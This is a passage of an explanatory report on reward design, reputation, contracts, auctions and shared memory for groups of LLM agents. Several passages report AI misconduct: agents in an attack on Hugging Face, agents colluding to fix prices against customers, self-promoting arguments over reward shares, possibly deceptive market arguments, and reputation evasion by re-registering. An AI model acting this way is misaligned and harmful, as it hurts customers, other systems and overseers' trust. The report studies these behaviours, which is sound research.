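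In Wang and colleagues' experiments on Graph Node Classification, teams of ten averaged about 27 points more than single agents, so each extra agent added about 3 points on average. The team scores had a standard deviation of 8.5 points. If teams of nine vary as much, the difference between one run with an agent and one run without it has a standard deviation of about 12 points, four times the average contribution. Reducing this to 2 points would require averaging 36 pairs of 12-hour runs. Difference rewards are therefore more practical for a single code change, which a verifier can remove and re-score in minutes, than for an agent's whole week of work.

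### Letting the agents negotiate

Agents can also negotiate the division of the reward themselves. *Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen et al., 2025) gave agents a standard format for announcing a planned action, proposing a payment and answering other agents' proposals. Before acting, each agent considers whether its plan would help or harm the others, and asks for or offers a payment accordingly. After the task, each agent estimates its contribution from the record and negotiates a final division.

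In the simplest test, one agent has to pull a lever and lose 1 so that the other can go through a door and gain 10. Pulling the lever benefits the first agent only if the other shares its gain. If the agent at the door gives the other 5.5, both end up with 4.5. Hua and colleagues ran this game with the model DeepSeek-V3. Agents that could not negotiate consistently failed, and ordinary negotiation worked only occasionally. Agents that considered their effects on each other cooperated, but the first to reach an agreement often took an unfair share. Adding the final estimate of contributions made the division fairer.

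In a longer game, four agents had ten turns to defeat a monster. An agent earned 2 points for attacking but only 0.5 for healing a teammate or drawing the monster's attention away from the others. Across what appear to be three runs at each of three difficulty levels, agents using ordinary negotiation never did enough damage to win. Agents using Shapley-Coop did so in eight of the nine runs. At the easiest level, they drew the monster's attention 17 times, compared with once under ordinary negotiation.

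This is a large improvement, but the payments may not be the cause. The Shapley-Coop prompts also told each agent to think about how its actions would affect its teammates, which is good advice in this game whether or not anyone gets paid. The experiment had no group that received the advice without the payments.

The final calculation also fails to give Shapley values. The published formula takes the group's result minus the result without the agent, and averages this one number with weights that add up to 1, so it returns the difference reward. In the compression example, A, B and C would receive 0, 0 and 30 instead of their Shapley values of 35, 35 and 20.

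Hua and colleagues also had six agents play the staff of a software company and divide the reward for two small applications. They compared each agent's share with a range based on its code, decisions, documents and bug fixes. Seven of the twelve shares fell within their ranges. In one project, the chief technology officer and the programmer each received 25%, although the officer's range was 5.0% to 11.7% and the programmer's started at 30.9%. The agents had argued at length for their own importance ("Without me, no app exists," wrote the programmer in the other project), so a negotiated share may partly reflect how well an agent argues. The test didn't measure whether the software was any better. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't adjust prices during the work, which would be a serious limit for a group that runs for days.

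### A reward for individual quality

Economists call a free-riding problem a public goods game when each player pays for its own contribution to something that everyone shares. In Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Contributes!*, several models play such a game by answering the same question in turn. Each model sees either the previous answer or all the earlier ones, and the last answer counts as the group's. The system is called MAC-SPGG, and agent *i*'s reward is

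*R*ᵢ = (ρ/*n*)*C* + γ(*c*ᵢ/*B*)*C* − cost − penalty

where *C* is the score of the final answer, *B* is the pass mark and *c*ᵢ is the score of the agent's own answer. The constants ρ and γ set the size of the two payments, and the penalty applies only if the group fails. The first term is an equal split. The second pays each agent for the quality of its own answer, and pays more when the group does well.

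Suppose the first of several agents can give a careful answer that scores 60 and costs 8, or a careless one that scores 30 and costs 4. The pass mark is 50, and later agents will bring the final score to 80 either way. If ρ/*n* is 0.2, the equal split gives the agent 16, which leaves 8 after the cost of a careful answer or 12 after the cost of a careless one. With γ at 0.2, the second term adds 19.2 for the careful answer and 9.6 for the careless one. The agent then keeps 27.2 if it is careful and 21.6 if it is careless.

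This rule needs only one extra score per agent and no reruns. But it rewards an answer that looks good on its own, whether or not it helps anyone. An agent that only warned its successors about a mistake might receive very little reward.

Liang and colleagues prove that, for suitable values of ρ, γ and the penalty, the game has only one equilibrium, in which every agent contributes and the group passes. The proof requires strong conditions. It assumes that a model's answer always has some value, so each agent makes a minimum contribution even without an incentive. In the paper's preprint, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that the result depends on this assumption as well as on the reward. The proof also requires ρ/*n* to be greater than the cost of one more point of quality. The last agent's score is the group's score, so for that agent this condition is *b*/*n* > *c*, under which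 free riding wouldn't benefit it anyway. The second term matters mainly for the earlier agents.

The experiments used three small models: SmolLM2-1.7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. Each model had its own controller, trained with reinforcement learning, that set how the model generated its answer.

| Method | Programming | General knowledge | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model on each test | 72.6% | 70% | 92% |
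| Majority vote | Not applicable | 71% | 84% |
| Debate | Not applicable | 66% | 86% |
| Central coordinator | 70.7% | 64% | 89% |
| MAC-SPGG, seeing the previous answer | 67.1% | 75% | 95% |
| MAC-SPGG, seeing all earlier answers | 73.8% | 69% | 93% |

The better version of MAC-SPGG beat the best single model by 1 to 5 percentage points, but neither version was best on every test. Switching the mechanism on raised accuracy in mathematics by 14 to 21 points, though much of that gain made up for what the models had lost by working in a chain. Without the mechanism, the groups scored 74% to 79%, compared with 92% for Qwen alone.

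The order of the models mattered even more. The best order beat the worst by 29 to 35 points, depending on the test and on what the models could see, and the worst orders all ended with the smallest model. The experiment also compared the whole mechanism with no mechanism, not with the same training on an equal split alone, so it can't show that the extra term in the reward made the difference. Each model also answered only once per question, which is very different from a week of shared work.

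### Training agents together

When a company trains agents as a group, it must decide whether to score each agent on the team's result or its own. A team reward gives every agent a reason to help the others, but much of the score depends on what the others did. Suppose the team's score is the sum of ten agents' contributions, which vary independently and by the same amount. The score then has ten times the variance of a single agent's contribution, so the trainer needs about ten times as many attempts to measure the effect of one agent's behaviour equally well. Meanwhile, training will sometimes reinforce an agent's bad habit because its teammates happened to do well.

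An individual reward is less noisy, but training on it makes an agent less likely to post findings that help others overtake it. This can happen even when all the agents are copies of one model, because each copy is rewarded only for its own score.

Difference rewards combine some of the advantages of both. Ray mentions a 2018 training method by Foerster and colleagues that assigns credit similarly. It uses a learned estimate of how the team would have done if one agent had acted differently, so the trainer doesn't have to rerun the team for every agent. The credit is only as accurate as the estimate, and a week of work by a large group is much harder to predict than a short game.

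The reward also has to account for how many tokens the agents use. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's research system beat a single agent by 90.2% on an internal test but used 3.75 times as many tokens. A reward based only on results would favour starting more agents, however little each one added. Epoch AI expected joint training to stop models from starting 50 agents for a simple task, but that can work only if extra agents lower the reward.

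OpenAI has said little about how it handles these choices when it trains agents to message one another. Noam Brown said the agents are encouraged to achieve objectives together. This suggests a team reward, but Understanding AI's account of his interviews doesn't mention how OpenAI divides the credit. Brown called the behaviour "a very difficult thing to train". Earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone, so messages from other agents distracted them, and they seemed to prefer working by themselves. He mainly credited the later success to models becoming more general and powerful.

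According to Understanding AI, some of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 made sacrifices to advance the group's aim. A team reward could produce such behaviour, since an agent loses nothing by giving up its own result if the group does better. The attack also shows why training agents to cooperate is not enough, because they may cooperate just as readily on something the designer never wanted.

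Trainers can also reward particular communication skills. Stengel-Eskin's *Multi-Model Training for Multi-Agent Communication Skills* proposes games between a speaker and a listener to teach models to express the right amount of confidence, explain their reasoning faithfully, and accept good persuasion while resisting bad. For example, a trainer could reward the speaker when the listener reaches the right answer. The speaker would then gain by admitting doubt when it is likely to be wrong. These games often use small models to help train larger ones, which should reduce the compute needed to play them many times.

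### Rewards that exist only in the prompt

The agents in Shapley-Coop received points they could not spend, which existed only in the game and in the text they read. If such points reliably changed what agents do, a designer could set up elaborate reward schemes without any training.

The evidence against this comes mostly from tasks with right answers. Zhou and Ackerman found that promising a model rewards barely changed the quality of its work, and Belotti and colleagues found no effect from payments. Su (2026) found a similar result in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, using two models and 60 personal-assistant tasks. In 240 runs, describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on success (*p* = 0.62), but changing the resources that the software allocated raised success on the hardest tasks from 60% to 100%.

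Su interprets resource allocation as a real incentive if it depends on verified results and the agent can use what it receives. But more resources improve an agent's work whether or not it wants them, so the result doesn't show that the agent tried harder to earn them. The extra resources also multiplied costs by 4.8, so even perfect success would lower the cost per completed task only where the agent succeeded less than about 21% of the time without them. The study tested agents working alone, so it doesn't show how a group would respond.

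Stated payoffs do seem to affect which action an agent chooses. The agents in the monster game mostly neglected the poorly paid protective moves until they could negotiate payments for them. Su also cites earlier findings that emotional wording changes what a model writes, though giving a model a persona does not reliably improve its performance. These results are compatible if a payoff in a prompt works as information about what the agent should aim for. That information can change the agent's choice between attacking and healing, but a bonus adds nothing useful when a model is already trying to solve a mathematics problem.

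This raises the objection that the agents are acting out incentives instead of having them. A model told that it is a self-interested player with a table of points may imitate such a player, much as it would write dialogue for a greedy character. Liang and colleagues partly accept this, writing that language models are "not inherently utility-maximizing" and that prompts and training have to induce the behaviour.

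The difference matters if the group runs for a long time, because acted self-interest depends on the words in the prompt. It may disappear when the scaffold summarises the context, or change when another agent posts a message promising different rewards. In a shorter run, a designer may not care about the difference as long as the agents behave as intended. Su claims only that resources and permissions can play the same causal role for an agent that pay and authority play for an employee, not that agents have needs or feelings.

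A designer can test whether an agent responds to the promised reward or to the actual consequences by varying the two separately. If the agent's behaviour follows the promise even when the scaffold gives no reward, the agent is responding to the words. If its behaviour changes with what the scaffold keeps, funds or trains on, the reward rule is affecting the group, and the designer has more reason to spend computing time on measuring contributions accurately.

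## Reputation, contracts and bidding between agents with separate goals

A designer who controls a whole group of agents can pool their rewards so that no agent gains by withholding its findings. This is rarely possible when the agents work for different people. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent, for example, have separate goals. The operator of the platform where they meet can set rules for their dealings but cannot change those goals.

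Suppose agents A and B from the compression project now work for rival companies that refuse to pool computing time. They are back in the original sharing game. Each gets 3 hours of computing time if both share their findings and 1 hour if both withhold them. If only one shares, it gets nothing and the other gets 5 hours. Repetition, reputation, a mediator or a contract can make sharing the better choice.

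### Repetition and reputation

Suppose there is a chance δ (delta) of another round after each one. Both agents share until one of them withholds, and from then on both withhold permanently. An agent that keeps sharing can expect 3/(1 − δ) hours in total, because the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ). An agent that withholds gets 5 hours now and 1 hour in every later round. Sharing is at least as good when

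3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

This simplifies to δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5, so cooperation can hold if the chance of another round is at least 50%.

Permanent punishment is harsh because a single mistake ends cooperation for good. Tit-for-tat, in which each agent copies what the other did in the previous round, is milder. An agent that withholds once and then shares again gets 5 and then 0, instead of 3 and 3. Sharing in both rounds is at least as good only if 3 + 3δ ≥ 5, so δ, the chance of another round, must be at least two-thirds.

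The agents also must not know which round is the last. If they know, both withhold in that round because neither can be punished afterward. They then have nothing to lose by withholding in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Reputation extends the threat of punishment to agents that may never meet again. If A withholds from B, the platform records it, and A's later partners withhold from A. If every partner checks the record, the chance of another round, δ, must again be at least 0.5 for sharing to be A's better choice. If only a fraction *q* of partners check and the rest share with anyone, the condition becomes *q*δ ≥ 0.5. When δ is 0.8, at least 62.5% of partners have to check.

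A simple record can lead agents to punish the wrong agent. If C withholds from A as a punishment, C's record shows that it withheld, and C's next partner may punish C for it. The partner can avoid this mistake only by looking up what A had done before, so the record has to cover partners of partners.

### Mediators and contracts

A mediator is a third party that makes the choice for any agent that delegates to it. Suppose the mediator announces that it will share for both agents if both delegate, and withhold for an agent that delegates alone. If B delegates, A gets 3 hours by delegating, 1 by withholding and none by sharing on its own. If B does not delegate, A gets the same result from delegating as from withholding. Delegating is therefore never worse than the alternatives, even in a single round with no records. A scaffold could implement the mediator as a program that collects a file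 of findings from each agent and releases either both files or neither.

A contract instead changes the payoffs through a transfer between the agents. Suppose A and B agree that if one withholds while the other shares, the one that withholds must give the other 3 hours.

| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| A withholds | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

Sharing now gives each agent more hours whatever the other does, and any payment above 2 hours would have this effect. The platform doesn't have to supply any hours, because the contract only moves them from one agent to the other. But the platform has to be able to tell when an agent has withheld something and to collect the payment.

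### CoopEval's comparison of the four mechanisms

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, prove that all four mechanisms can support cooperation. If some outcome is better for every player than an equilibrium of the original game, each mechanism creates an equilibrium with that better outcome. (Repetition and reputation also need a high enough chance of another round.) However, everyone defecting, the general term for choices like withholding, remains an equilibrium too. The theorem therefore can't predict which equilibrium language models will reach, so the researchers tested six of them on four games:

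- In the prisoner's dilemma, two players face the same kind of choice as A and B.
- In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices differ, both receive the lower one, plus $2 for the player who named it and minus $2 for the other. Each player therefore wants to go slightly lower than the other.
- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns.
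- In the public goods game, three players decide whether to pay into a fund that benefits all of them.

The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Each was prompted to maximise its own points. In the games with mediators or contracts, every player proposed one, and the players voted and then played under the winning proposal. In the repeated games, the chance of another round was 0.8, and players saw the last three rounds.

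The table shows average scores on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The last column gives the scores after 1,000 steps of simulated selection, in which better-scoring models became more common.

| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | Not calculated |
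| Reputation, including partners of partners | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, the recent models nearly always defected, whether or not they used reasoning. Only GPT-4o, the oldest, often cooperated.

Reputation did worst, and it did even worse with the fuller record that the theorem relies on. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that models do better when they can easily see how a mechanism changes their choice. Under a contract they are shown the new payoffs, and with a mediator they only decide whether to delegate, but they have to interpret a reputation record. In their reasoning, the models also mentioned uncertainty about other players far more often under reputation than under any other mechanism.

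Other results suggest that the models were not weighing future losses as the theory assumes. With the reputation mechanism in place, they cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. In further tests on the prisoner's dilemma, reputation worked better when another round was less likely, even though that should weaken the threat of future punishment.

The average score under contracts was high, but individual scores were uneven. Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have received if everyone had cooperated, while Claude scored 0.56 and GPT-4o 0.45. Tewolde and colleagues comment that Claude could be "overly nice" under contracts. A platform that judged a contract only by the total score would miss such losses.

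The ranking may also depend on how the researchers implemented each mechanism. They tried only one or two versions of each, and their reputation system gave the agents no way to agree on what counted as bad behaviour. The games were much simpler than a week of shared work, where it may be unclear whether an agent withheld a finding or never had one.

### When successful strategies multiply

The selection in *CoopEval* used replicator dynamics, a rule from evolutionary game theory. A strategy's share of the population grows if it scores above average and shrinks if it scores below. In the simplest version,

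new share = old share × (strategy's score / average score)

Suppose half the agents in the sharing game always share, half always withhold, and they meet at random. Sharers average 1.5 hours and withholders 3, for an overall average of 2.25. Sharers fall to 0.5 × 1.5/2.25 = 33% of the population in the next generation and 18% in the one after. As they disappear, the overall average falls towards 1 hour. With the 3-hour contract, sharers average 3 hours and withholders 1.5, so sharers increase to 67% and then 78% of the population, and the overall average rises towards 3 hours.

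*CoopEval* found the same reversal. Without a mechanism, selection removed GPT-4o and the average score fell, but with repetition, a mediator or a contract, selection favoured the models that cooperated well with one another. The near-perfect scores in the table therefore come from populations after selection had removed most of the models that handled the mechanism badly. Results on an open platform that cannot exclude such models should be closer to the middle column.

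Selection did much more harm in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which studied larger groups. The researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies and then turn them into programs. Half the prompts asked for strategies that served the group, and half for selfish ones. Programs need much less computing power than models, so the researchers could test groups of up to 256 players. Each game lasted 20 rounds, and players saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round.

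Welfare, the total payoff of all players, generally fell as the share of selfish strategies grew, sometimes suddenly. In a public goods game, groups using Claude's or GPT's strategies collapsed when the cooperative share was around 40%. Gemini's strategies held up well in that game even when all were selfish. But when players harvested a shared resource that needed time to regrow, 64 of Gemini's cooperative strategies reached only about half the possible welfare. The exception to the general pattern was a game in which half the players had to contribute to prevent a disaster. Welfare there was highest with a roughly even mix of selfish and cooperative strategies, because contributions beyond the required half were wasted.

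The researchers then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of whoever was scoring better. The table shows the population's final welfare on a scale from 0% (the worst possible outcome) to 100% (the best).

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% |

In the public goods game, an agent got back 0.5 points for each point it contributed in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64, so free riding was more tempting in the larger group. Willis and colleagues also point out that a small group is more likely to consist entirely of cooperators, who then outscore other groups and attract imitators.

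Playing 20 rounds did not prevent the collapse. Two players can punish each other directly, but a player in an anonymous group of 64 can punish a free rider only by withholding from everyone. Good results from repeated play between pairs may therefore not carry over to large groups. The simulation does not predict what real users would do, because it also left out communication and records, and its simulated users cared only about payoffs.

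Choosing an agent can itself be a social dilemma. Madmon and Tennenholtz's *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* gives an example in which two companies choose agents to bargain over a contract. One company can also give its agent a tool for looking up market prices, to improve its bargaining position. Without a ban on the tool, both companies choose cheap models and that company adds the tool, for a combined payoff of 7.80. If the platform bans the tool, both still choose cheap models, but the combined payoff rises to 8.47. The example is invented, and a ban could also remove tools that create more value than they shift from one company to the other.

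### Bidding for tasks

Agents with separate goals may also need a way to decide who does which task. The computer scientist Reid Smith published an early solution, the contract net protocol, in 1980:

1. An agent with a task to hand out, called the manager, announces its requirements and a deadline for bids.
2. Agents that are free compare the task with their own abilities and decide whether to bid.
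3. The manager gives the task to the agent with the best bid.
4. The winner does the work and reports the result. It can also split the task and announce the parts, becoming a manager itself.

No agent needs to know everything the others can do, because each one judges its own suitability. Smith designed the protocol for machines that worked together on one problem, so he could assume their bids were honest. An agent with its own goals might exaggerate its abilities or its price.

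A second-price auction, which the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961, removes the reason to exaggerate the price. Suppose a task would take agent A 4 hours of computing time, agent B 6 and agent C 9. Each submits a sealed bid, and the lowest bidder wins and receives the amount of the second-lowest bid. If all three bid the hours they would need, A wins and receives 6 hours, 2 more than it needs.

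A's bid affects whether it wins but not how much it receives. Bidding 5 would change nothing, while bidding 7 would lose A the task and its gain of 2 hours. B cannot gain by bidding too low either. If it bid 3, it would win but receive only 4 hours for work that takes 6. If the winner instead received its own bid, A would try to bid just under 6 and would have to guess B's bid.

This argument assumes that agents know their own costs. Suppose ten copies of a model bid for a task that would take any of them 10 hours, and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 3 hours. On average, the lowest estimate is about 5.4 hours, which is 1.54 standard deviations too low, and the second-lowest is about 7 hours. The winner is paid the second-lowest bid, so it receives about 7 hours' pay for 10 hours of work. Economists call this the winner's curse. Because the copies don't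 differ in ability, the auction only selects the one that underestimated the task the most.

A manager can reduce this problem by relying on past results as well as bids. Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, built such a system around a blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter. When agents bid for a task, the system gives each one a matching score:

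score = λ₁ × skill match + λ₂ × reputation − λ₃ × current workload

The weights λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ set how much each part counts. After each task, the system moves the agent's reputation and skill ratings part of the way towards its latest results.

The researchers simulated 20 GPT-4 agents for 50 rounds. The success rate rose from 80% to 94%, and the share of available tasks that agents bid for fell from 92% to 55%, which suggests that they became more selective. However, the agents did not carry out the tasks. A formula set the chance of success from an agent's listed skills and workload, two factors the matching rule already used. The researchers also reported no comparison with another allocation rule.

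The test also could not show what happens when agents misjudge themselves, because the formula treated their listed skills as their real skills. The ratings start from each agent's own declaration, so an agent that overrates itself would have an advantage until its results lowered its rating. Suppose each new result counts for a tenth of the updated rating. If an agent declares a skill of 0.9 but performs at 0.3, its rating would take 18 tasks to fall below 0.4, the level at which the system stops listing the skill.

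### Markets for answers and services

Agents can also trade on whether a claim is true, so that the price reflects the group's confidence in it. *From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this with two copies of the same model. One copy, the market maker, answers a question and gives a probability. The other, the trader, then argues for whatever would change that probability the most. The market maker reconsiders, and the two repeat this exchange until the market maker's last three probabilities are within 0.2 of one another or it has given ten judgments.

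The final answers were usually more accurate than the first ones, but the gains depended on the model family. Across five sets of questions, Qwen models gained an average of 6 to 10 points. GPT models ranged from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 2.7, and Llama models from a loss of 0.9 to a gain of 5. Comparing final answers with first answers favours the market, because letting a model reconsider up to nine times might improve its accuracy under any method. Gho and colleagues report accuracy up to 8% higher than with debate between models, though debate sometimes produced larger improvements over its own starting point.

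Gho and colleagues' trader has no money at stake, which removes the usual reason for traders to be honest. *A Multi-Agent Prediction Market based on Partially Observable Stochastic Game* (2012) uses a logarithmic scoring rule, which rewards traders for revealing their true beliefs. A trader that moves the probability from *p* to *q* receives ln(*q*/*p*) if the claim is true and ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)) if it is false. If the market stands at 50% and a trader believes 80%, moving the market to 80% earns it 0.19 on average, but moving it to 99% loses 0.24. A trader whose only aim is to move the probability as far as possible would still choose 99%. Gho and colleagues acknowledge that their trader's goal could lead to deceptive arguments, but they did not test whether it does.

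*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), by Microsoft researchers, simulates a market for services instead of answers. Customers' agents search for restaurants or building contractors, question the businesses' agents, and pay for an offer. A purchase has value only if it includes everything the customer asked for, and customer welfare is that value minus the price. When the search returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible welfare.

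Outcomes were worse with ordinary search, and they worsened further as the number of search results rose from 3 to 100. Over that range, welfare fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses. Gemini contacted all of them but did no better.

The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, which made a fast response 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better offer. A business there would gain more by spending on speed than on quality or lower prices. Bansal and colleagues think this tendency partly explains why longer lists did harm, since contacting more unsuitable businesses makes a poor early offer more likely. A platform could counter the tendency by collecting offers until a deadline and showing them together in random order, as in a sealed-bid auction.

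### How the same mechanisms support collusion

The sharing game also describes two sellers setting prices, where keeping the price high corresponds to sharing and cutting it corresponds to withholding. The sellers can sustain high prices under the same condition as before, a chance of at least 0.5 that they will meet again. Their cooperation makes customers pay more.

Collusion should be harder with more sellers. Suppose *n* sellers split a market equally at a high price, and a seller that undercuts the others takes the whole market for one round but earns nothing afterwards. Keeping the price high is worthwhile only if the chance of another round is at least 1 − 1/*n*, which is 0.67 for three sellers and 0.88 for eight.

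Anthropic tested this kind of game with groups of three to eight agents that had identical wholesale costs and instructions to maximise their own profits. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents used the public list of offers to match one another's prices to the penny.

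The messages are clear evidence of an agreement. Matching prices are weaker evidence, because competition also pushes sellers with identical costs towards the same price. Collusion would keep prices well above the wholesale cost, but Anthropic calls the behaviour collusion without publishing the margins. It also doesn't report the number of runs, so the frequency of the behaviour is unknown.

Bidders for tasks can collude too, and the second-price auction makes it unusually easy. In the earlier example, B and C could agree to bid 20 hours. A would still bid its true cost of 4 but would receive 20 hours instead of 6, and the three could take turns winning. Neither B nor C could gain by breaking the agreement, because each would have to bid below 4 to win, which is less than its own cost. If the winner received its own bid, A would have to bid close to 20 to profit from the agreement, and B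 could undercut it. The designer can limit the damage by setting a maximum payment of, for example, 10 hours, so that the agreement can raise the price from 6 hours to at most 10.

A designer may need the same agents to cooperate on one thing and compete on another. In the compression project, agents could share findings in a public log but submit sealed bids, with no private messages and only the winner announced. This makes agreements between bidders harder to reach and enforce, though agents that often bid against each other may still learn to keep bids high. Tewolde recommends asking who benefits from cooperation and who loses from it, instead of assuming that more cooperation is safer.

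### Agents that can be copied or restarted

Reputation deters an agent only if the agent cannot escape a bad record. Anthropic observes that agents enter markets with "no reputation to lose" and their operators can copy or repurpose them at will. An operator whose agent has cheated may be able to restart it under a new name.

If newcomers to the sharing game receive the same trust as agents with clean records, an agent can withhold in every round, change its name each time and keep getting 5 hours. The platform could deter this by charging a fee for each new name. A cheating agent gains 2 hours now and pays the fee only if there is another round, so honesty is at least as good when δ × fee ≥ 2. If the chance of another round is 0.8, the fee must be at least 2.5 hours. Honest agents pay it only once because they keep their names. The platform could instead make newcomers earn trust, but this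 also penalises honest newcomers.

In the system built by Qi and colleagues, an agent can escape a low reputation by registering again with a new cryptographic key. Agents generate these keys themselves, and every new agent in the simulation started with a reputation of 0.5. After 50 rounds, reputations ranged from 0.43 to 0.56, so the lowest-rated agent could have improved its standing by re-registering.

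If an agent with an excellent record is copied nine times, the platform also has to decide whether all ten agents share that record. If each has its own, the nine new agents start with no reputation to lose. A shared record creates a free-riding problem, because an agent that cheats keeps the whole gain while all ten lose trust.

In theory, identical copies could also cooperate without any record. If A knows that B will make the same choice, the only possible outcomes are 3 hours each or 1 hour each, and sharing is better. Tewolde reports that models cooperated more in experiments when told they were similar to the other player. But an arbitrary similarity score had nearly the same effect as one from a meaningful test, so a false claim of similarity might work just as well. Copies can also make the same bad choice. In Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could communicate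 settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time.

Attaching the record to whoever can bear the consequences is more dependable. On an open platform, that is the person or company running the agents, so a fine or ban still applies if they copy or rename an agent. Within one designer's group, the record can be attached to the position an agent fills, as with any reward or penalty that has to last through a reset. The scaffold also has to note which model filled the position, because one model's good record is weak evidence about its replacement.

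## How a group keeps and builds on what it learns

Most of what an agent learns disappears when its session ends, so a group improves over several days only if something outside the session improves. Four things can:

- The product is the work itself, such as the compression program.
- The shared memory holds what agents leave for one another, including results, tools and notes on failed ideas.
- The rules cover who does what, what agents post and which tests a new version has to pass.
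- The models' weights change only if someone trains the models again.

Each of these can improve without the others. The compression program might not improve between Monday and Tuesday evening, but if the agents have recorded six failed ideas, Wednesday's agents have a better starting point. Few designers can retrain a model during a job, so research on long-running groups mostly concerns the first three.

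### One cycle of improvement

Each cycle of improvement has three steps. Variation produces different candidates, selection picks some of them, and retention saves those for the next round. Suppose the ten agents write 60 versions of the compression program on Monday. The verifier rejects the 20 that fail to restore a file and ranks the other 40 by size. The scaffold saves the best three along with the agents' notes, and on Tuesday each agent starts from one of the three.

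A failure at any step spoils the cycle. If all ten agents try the same idea, the verifier has little to choose from. If the verifier rewards versions tuned to its test files, it selects the wrong ones. If the scaffold saves only the code, Tuesday's agents have no record of why it works and may repeat Monday's failures.

The cycle is fastest for the product, because a verifier can score a program in minutes. A note takes longer to judge because it has no score of its own, and its value depends on what later agents do with it. Rules are slower still, because the whole group has to work under a rule before anyone can judge it. Suppose the program shrinks by an average of 1% a day, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, and a new rule would raise the average to 1.2%. The designer would need about 50 days under each rule before the difference was twice its standard error, so a group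 that runs for a week can't learn from its own results whether such a rule helps.

### Engram's chain of agents

*Improving Coherence and Persistence in Agentic AI for System Optimization* (Karimi, Noorbakhsh et al., 2026) describes Engram, a system that passes work along a chain of agents. Each agent forms a hypothesis, changes the code, runs it in a simulator and studies the results, repeating these steps until it decides to stop. It leaves its code, logs and results in an archive. It also adds a summary to a short research digest, listing what it tried, what failed and what to do next. The next agent starts with an empty context window, reads the digest and looks up details in the archive only when it needs them.

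The researchers compared Engram with three evolutionary search methods. In these, a program picks high-scoring versions of the code, puts them into a fixed prompt and has a model write a new variant. The prompt includes earlier code and scores but not the reasoning behind them. They also tested Glia, which takes the best result from four independent agents. They ran every method ten times with OpenAI's o3 model, using 100 evaluations per run.

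The main task was to find the cheapest way to copy a large dataset to cloud data centres around the world. Engram's best run found a plan costing $625, slightly less than the $626 plan from a method designed by human researchers. The best plans from the evolutionary methods cost $640 to $696, and Glia's cost $687. Engram's average was $662, so a typical run did worse than the human method. With the newer GPT-5.2, Engram found a different approach that consistently beat the human method, at $622.

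The advantage was smaller on some other problems. When the task was to reorder database tables so that a model could reuse earlier computation, Engram scored 0.721, Glia 0.719 and OpenEvolve, one of the evolutionary methods, 0.714. Engram beat OpenEvolve on four of six further problems, one by only 0.001, and roughly tied on the other two.

Karimi and colleagues also removed parts of Engram to see which ones mattered on the data-copying task.

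| Version | Average best cost |
|---|---|
| One agent with a single context | $902 |
| One agent that summarises its older context | $765 |
| A chain of fresh agents that pass on only the best code | $700 |
| Full Engram, with archive and digest | $662 |

Passing the best code to fresh agents accounts for $202 of the $240 improvement, and the written knowledge for the other $38. Removing the digest did more harm than removing the archive, though both effects were modest. Restarting agents from the best version is therefore the first thing to try on a small budget, and adding a short digest is the second.

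### CORAL's shared memory

Engram runs one agent at a time, while *CORAL* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lets several agents build a memory together. Each agent works on its own copy of the files and communicates with the others mainly through a shared folder with three parts. One part stores every attempt with its score, another stores notes, and the third stores skills, which are instructions with working scripts that other agents can reuse. The agents decide what to read, what to write and how to organise the folder.

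Agents can forget to use the memory, or spend hours on tiny adjustments. To counter this, CORAL's scaffold reminds each agent to write down observations as it works. After a fixed number of attempts, it reminds the agent to tidy the notes and turn useful procedures into skills. If the agent goes several rounds without improving, the scaffold prompts it to consider a change of direction.

With Claude Opus 4.6, a single CORAL agent matched or beat three evolutionary methods on all 11 mathematical and computing tasks. It typically needed 5 to 20 evaluations, while the other methods needed 60 to 100. The paper claims new records on eight of the tasks, but its table of rounded scores shows six results better than the previous record, four equal to it and one slightly worse.

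One of the largest gains from adding agents came on an Anthropic programming exercise, where the aim is to make code run in as few processor cycles as possible. The previous record was 1,363 cycles. One CORAL agent reached 1,350, and a group of four reached 1,103. On a hard packing puzzle, four agents scored 84.2 and one scored 80.2. With MiniMax M2.5, an openly available model, four agents beat one on all 11 other tasks, by 0.15% to 20.8%.

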